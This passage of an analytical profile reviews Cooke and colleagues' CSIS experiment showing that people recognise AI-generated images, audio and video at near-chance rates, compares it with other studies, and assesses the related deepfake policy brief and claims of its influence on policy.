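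Neither piece proposes an agreement with China, so it isn't clear what kind of international control she has in mind.

### Advice on congressional bills

CSIS also says that Cooke has been "an expert technical adviser for several U.S. congressional AI bills". It doesn't say which bills or when, and no public source links her to a particular one. This is not very surprising, because bills list their sponsors but not the outside experts their sponsors' staff consulted.

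The claim is plausible, since her fellowship trained people for this kind of work and two others in her cohort went to Senate offices. But "adviser" could mean anything from drafting a technical definition to answering a few questions by phone. Until someone names the bills, outsiders can't tell whether her advice changed their wording or whether any of them became law.

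## The study of whether people can recognise AI-generated media

During her fellowship at CSIS, Cooke led an experiment on whether people can tell real images, video and sound from synthetic media (content that AI has generated or altered). Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) released the results in March 2024 as *As Good as a Coin Toss*. The magazine *Communications of the ACM* published an edited version in October 2025 (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025). Her co-authors included Abigail Edwards, a research associate at CSIS, and Sophia Barkoff and Kathryn Kelly, who were interns there.

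### How the experiment worked

The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. They collected 124,187 judgements from 1,276 fluent English speakers in North America, recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The participants' ages roughly matched those of the US population.

Each person took one of two online surveys. One had 96 images followed by audio and video clips, and the other had only clips. The images showed faces, animals, food or landscapes. Every clip had one person speaking for five or six seconds in one of 13 languages. Thirty of the videos played with sound in one survey and silently in the other, so the researchers could measure how much the sound helped.

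About half of the material was synthetic, all of it made with tools that the public could buy or download before 2024. The researchers matched the synthetic material with real material of similar content and quality.

The surveys imitated a social media feed. Cooke and her colleagues asked participants to scroll through the items at their usual browsing speed. Unlike in many earlier experiments, participants weren't told how many fakes to expect or whether each answer was right, because people don't get that information on a real feed.

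### What people got right

| What people judged | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything | 51.2% |
| Images | 49.4% |
| Silent video | 50.7% |
| Audio | 53.7% |
| Video with sound | 54.5% |
| Images of faces | 46.6% |
| Images of food | 49.9% |
| Images of animals | 51.7% |
| Images of landscapes | 54.7% |
| Clips in a language they spoke | 54.5% |
| Clips in a foreign language | 51.3% |

Every figure in the table is within five percentage points of the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The language effect is statistically significant, but with so many judgements, even tiny differences can be. Its Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, was less than 0.1 for each type of clip, and researchers usually count 0.2 as small.

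Age mattered somewhat more, but it explained only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Older people did worse, especially on material with sound, which the researchers thought might be due to hearing loss.

People who said they were highly familiar with deepfakes did not do significantly better than people who said they were unfamiliar, scoring 51.9 per cent against 51.1 per cent. The fakes may have been too good for knowledge to help, or what people knew about deepfakes may not have included how to spot one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it relied on people to rate their own knowledge.

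The researchers suggest that faces were hard to judge because people take in a face as a whole but recognise an object by its parts, which gives them more chance of noticing a flaw in an object. Another possible reason is that all the synthetic faces came from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that is very good at faces. Faces were still harder after the researchers allowed for the type of generator, but later evidence from Microsoft suggests that the type matters a lot.

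The figure for video with sound is the hardest to interpret. For other material, people chose between "authentic" and "synthetic", but for these clips they had four options, because the picture, the sound, both or neither could be fake. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers scored these answers, so it is unclear what score to expect from guessing. Sound seemed to help, since accuracy on the thirty repeated videos rose from 50.7 to 55.9 per cent when people could hear them, but the answer options had also changed.

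### Why accuracy alone is misleading

People judged 64.6 per cent of the authentic items correctly, but only 38.8 per cent of the items with synthetic content. Suppose that someone with these average scores sees 100 real items and 100 fakes:

| | Calls it real | Calls it fake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real items | 65 | 35 |
| 100 fakes | 61 | 39 |

This person calls 126 of the 200 items real, although only 100 are. This bias towards "real" makes them look good at recognising real items, but they also call 61 of the 100 fakes real. Someone who said "real" 63 per cent of the time without looking at the screen would do almost as well. When this person calls something real, there is about a 52 per cent chance that it is, compared with 50 per cent before they looked.

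Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d-prime. It converts the share of fakes that people call fake, and the share of real items that they call fake, into positions on a normal curve, and subtracts the second from the first:

d′ = z(0.388) − z(0.354) ≈ −0.28 + 0.37 = 0.09

A d-prime of zero means no ability to tell AI-generated media from real media. Someone with a d-prime of 1 and no bias would answer correctly about 69 per cent of the time. At 0.09, removing the bias would raise accuracy only to about 52 per cent.

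This limits what can be gained by making the public more suspicious. If the person in the example became wary enough to catch 50 fakes instead of 39, they would also reject about 46 real items instead of 35, so they would be hardly any better at telling what was real.

The overall score of near 50 per cent is an average, and some fakes were much more convincing than others. Only 10.7 per cent of people recognised the most convincing synthetic image, a face, as AI-generated. People guessing at random would have got about half right, so something about the picture must have persuaded people that it was real.

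### Limits of the experiment

The AI generators used in the study are now old. Cooke and colleagues warned in 2024 that people might already be worse at recognising AI-generated media than they were in the study, because the technology was improving so fast.

The surveys also left out much of what people use to judge a post, including captions, comments and account names, and participants could not look up a source. The researchers did this to test what people could detect by sight and sound alone. They argued that the results apply best where people scroll without thinking much. That is fair, but the results are little help in predicting how well someone would do if they stopped to check. An open-source investigator, for instance, would start with who posted a video and where.

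Two other features of the study could have raised the scores. Participants knew they were looking for fakes, which should have made them more alert than they would be on a real feed. They also had to use a computer, while many people scroll on phones, where the authors think they pay less attention. If so, people may do even worse in ordinary life.

### How it compares with other experiments

An earlier survey, *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023), had similar results. It tested about 3,000 people in the United States, Germany and China in 2022. Accuracy was below 50 per cent for images and never above 60 per cent for audio or text, and participants again tended to think that a human had made the material. Unlike Cooke's team, Frank, Herbert and colleagues found that familiarity with deepfakes made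 a significant difference.

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Microsoft's Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by over 12,500 players of an online quiz in August 2024. Players were right 62 per cent of the time, a higher score than in Cooke's study. The published totals imply that they judged about 59 per cent of the real images and 37 per cent of the AI images to be real. That gap of 22 points, against less than four in Cooke's study, means the players had a modest ability to tell the images apart.

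*As Good as a Coin Toss* notes that earlier work also found higher scores for video and audio. It attributes the difference to testing conditions, arguing that people do worse when they browse as they would on a feed, and cites another experiment in which distraction and short viewing times made detection harder. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, which would have required showing the same items both in a feed and under easier conditions.

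The choice of images probably explains some of the gap with Microsoft's results. Roca and colleagues mixed images that had obvious flaws with harder ones, and they thought players had learned to recognise the polished look of popular generators. Their players did best on pictures of people, the opposite of Cooke's result. However, they scored below 50 per cent on faces from generative adversarial networks, the kind of generator Cooke used, so her finding about faces may apply mainly to that kind. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) used difficult images from the generator Midjourney, and its 165 participants scored only 54 per cent.

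People still score above chance in some tests of newer tools. They got 60 per cent right in a test by Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, which included clips from Google's Veo 3 video generator. But those clips showed historical, film and nature scenes, while Cooke's showed people talking. Comparing generators within one experiment is more informative than comparing separate studies. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes an experiment in which detection fell substantially for images from more advanced models.

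The exact figure of 51.2 per cent therefore depends on the material and the setting. The broader conclusion, that people cannot reliably recognise AI-generated media, holds up better. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), people scored 66 per cent on fake videos with sound, so they were still wrong about one time in three.

The bias towards answering "real" may be less stable. Microsoft's players didn't show it, and the three images they misjudged most often were all genuine. Only 12.6 per cent recognised a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan as real; its light and colours looked unnatural. Sarfraz and colleagues also found that people often mistook real nature scenes for AI-generated images. People may have become more suspicious since Cooke ran her surveys, but these experiments differ too much to establish a trend.

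### The case made in *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*

Cooke and five colleagues used the findings in a policy paper, *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, which CSIS published a few days before the November 2024 US presidential election. They argued that people's ability to recognise deceptive synthetic media was still the main defence against it, that this defence had failed, and that the misuse of synthetic media was now an established threat to national security.

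The brief sorts AI-enabled deception into six categories:

- Gray zone warfare, which is hostile action short of open war. Groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia prepared AI-generated phishing messages for cyberattacks.
- Espionage and surveillance. Someone used synthetic media to invent an employee of a Washington think tank on LinkedIn, in what may have been a Russian operation.
- Military deception. Hackers broadcast a fake Vladimir Putin on Russian radio and television, declaring martial law because Ukrainian forces had invaded, and some people evacuated.
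- Domestic politics. A robocall in President Biden's voice urged thousands of people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary.
- Nonconsensual intimate media. One automated service made and published sexual images of an estimated 24,000 women and girls.
- Financial crime. An employee paid fraudsters $25 million after a week of messages and video meetings with fake versions of colleagues.

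Cooke and her colleagues thought AI spread fastest in the kinds of deception where it gave the deceiver a clear advantage, such as fraud. It had made less difference to political falsehoods, because it is already easy to share a real picture with a false caption. They also mentioned beneficial uses of the technology in scientific research and in aids for disabled people.

They worried more broadly that people would stop trusting authentic information. They pointed to Ukrainians who had become more sceptical of everything online after Russia's use of deepfakes, and to the Israel–Hamas war, in which both sides dismissed real footage as fake. People who trust nothing are slower to agree on what is happening in an emergency. They suggested that if trust had been lower when the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread in 2023, official denials might have taken longer to work and the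 market might have fallen further.

The experiment gives this worry limited support. People rejected more than a third of the authentic items, but they had been asked to look for fakes. There was also no earlier measurement to show whether trust had fallen.

The brief overstates the findings when it describes public tools as "capable of deceiving even the most discerning of observers". The experiment tested ordinary people, not forensic experts or professional fact-checkers, and participants were not allowed to investigate the items.

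### Do the countermeasures follow?

The brief recommends a mix of technological, regulatory and educational measures, but doesn't propose a particular tool, law or course. The more detailed version in *Communications of the ACM*, *As Good as a Coin Toss*, recommends detection software, watermarks, cryptographic signatures, records of a file's origin, databases of known fakes and lessons in fact-checking.

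The experiment supports the claim that people shouldn't rely on their eyes and ears to recognise AI-generated media. It didn't test these alternatives, so it can't show that they work better.

Roca and colleagues reported that Microsoft's own detection software was right more than 95 per cent of the time. But detectors do much worse on images from generators that they haven't trained on. In a November 2024 report on synthetic content, NIST, the US government's standards institute, cited one paper in which detectors were 61 to 70 per cent accurate in such tests and another in which they were 50 to 62 per cent accurate. These detectors were hardly better than the players of Microsoft's quiz.

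NIST warned that people can often remove watermarks and records of origin, and that anyone building on an open-source generator can easily strip out its safeguards. These measures should work better against careless users than against a foreign intelligence service.

The authors expected that training people to spot visual glitches would become less effective as fakes improve, but they still wanted schemes that teach people to compare sources and check facts. This distinction seems logical to me, since checking who published a video doesn't depend on how realistic it looks. However, the surveys prevented that kind of checking, so they provide no evidence on how well people do it.

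One proposal comes directly from the results. Many platforms play videos silently by default, and the authors suggested leaving the sound on for videos at higher risk of being deceptive, such as political clips before an election. People would give about five more correct answers in every hundred, unless that difference came from the different answer options in the study. The change might also do little for older people, who did worst on video with sound.

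Several of the six categories have little to do with spotting fakes in a social media feed. Phishing emails are text, which the experiment didn't include. A company can prevent a fraudulent transfer, however good the fake is, by requiring staff to confirm large payments through a separate channel. Detecting fake nonconsensual sexual images often doesn't protect victims, who suffer harm even when everyone knows the images are fake. These problems would need their own remedies just as much if people had scored 80 per cent.

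### Who has cited the research

CSIS credits Cooke with leading research cited by the United Nations, the US Congress, the MOD, the UK AI Safety Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS doesn't identify the research or the documents that cite it.

NIST's report on synthetic content lists *As Good as a Coin Toss* in its bibliography and links to it in a passage on using people to help detect synthetic content. The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced the report, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

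NIST mentions the study in half a sentence of the passage, reporting that it found performance "near chance". It cites the study alongside other research to support a general warning that people may not be able to detect synthetic content. The warning would stand without Cooke's study, and nothing in the passage suggests that the study changed NIST's advice, so the citation is not evidence of an effect on policy.

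The other four claims are plausible but unconfirmed, and they could mean very different things. A citation by Congress might appear in a committee report, a witness's written testimony or a Congressional Research Service briefing, and only some of these would show that a legislator had noticed the work. The MOD might have cited something other than the detection study, since Cooke had worked on military AI there.

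Her FAS biography goes further, saying that her work has "informed" government policy frameworks, national AI legislation and industry practice. Confirming that for the detection study would require evidence of a rule or decision that changed because of it, such as a platform's decision to leave the sound on or an agency's decision to stop relying on staff to spot fakes. The NIST report doesn't include such an example.
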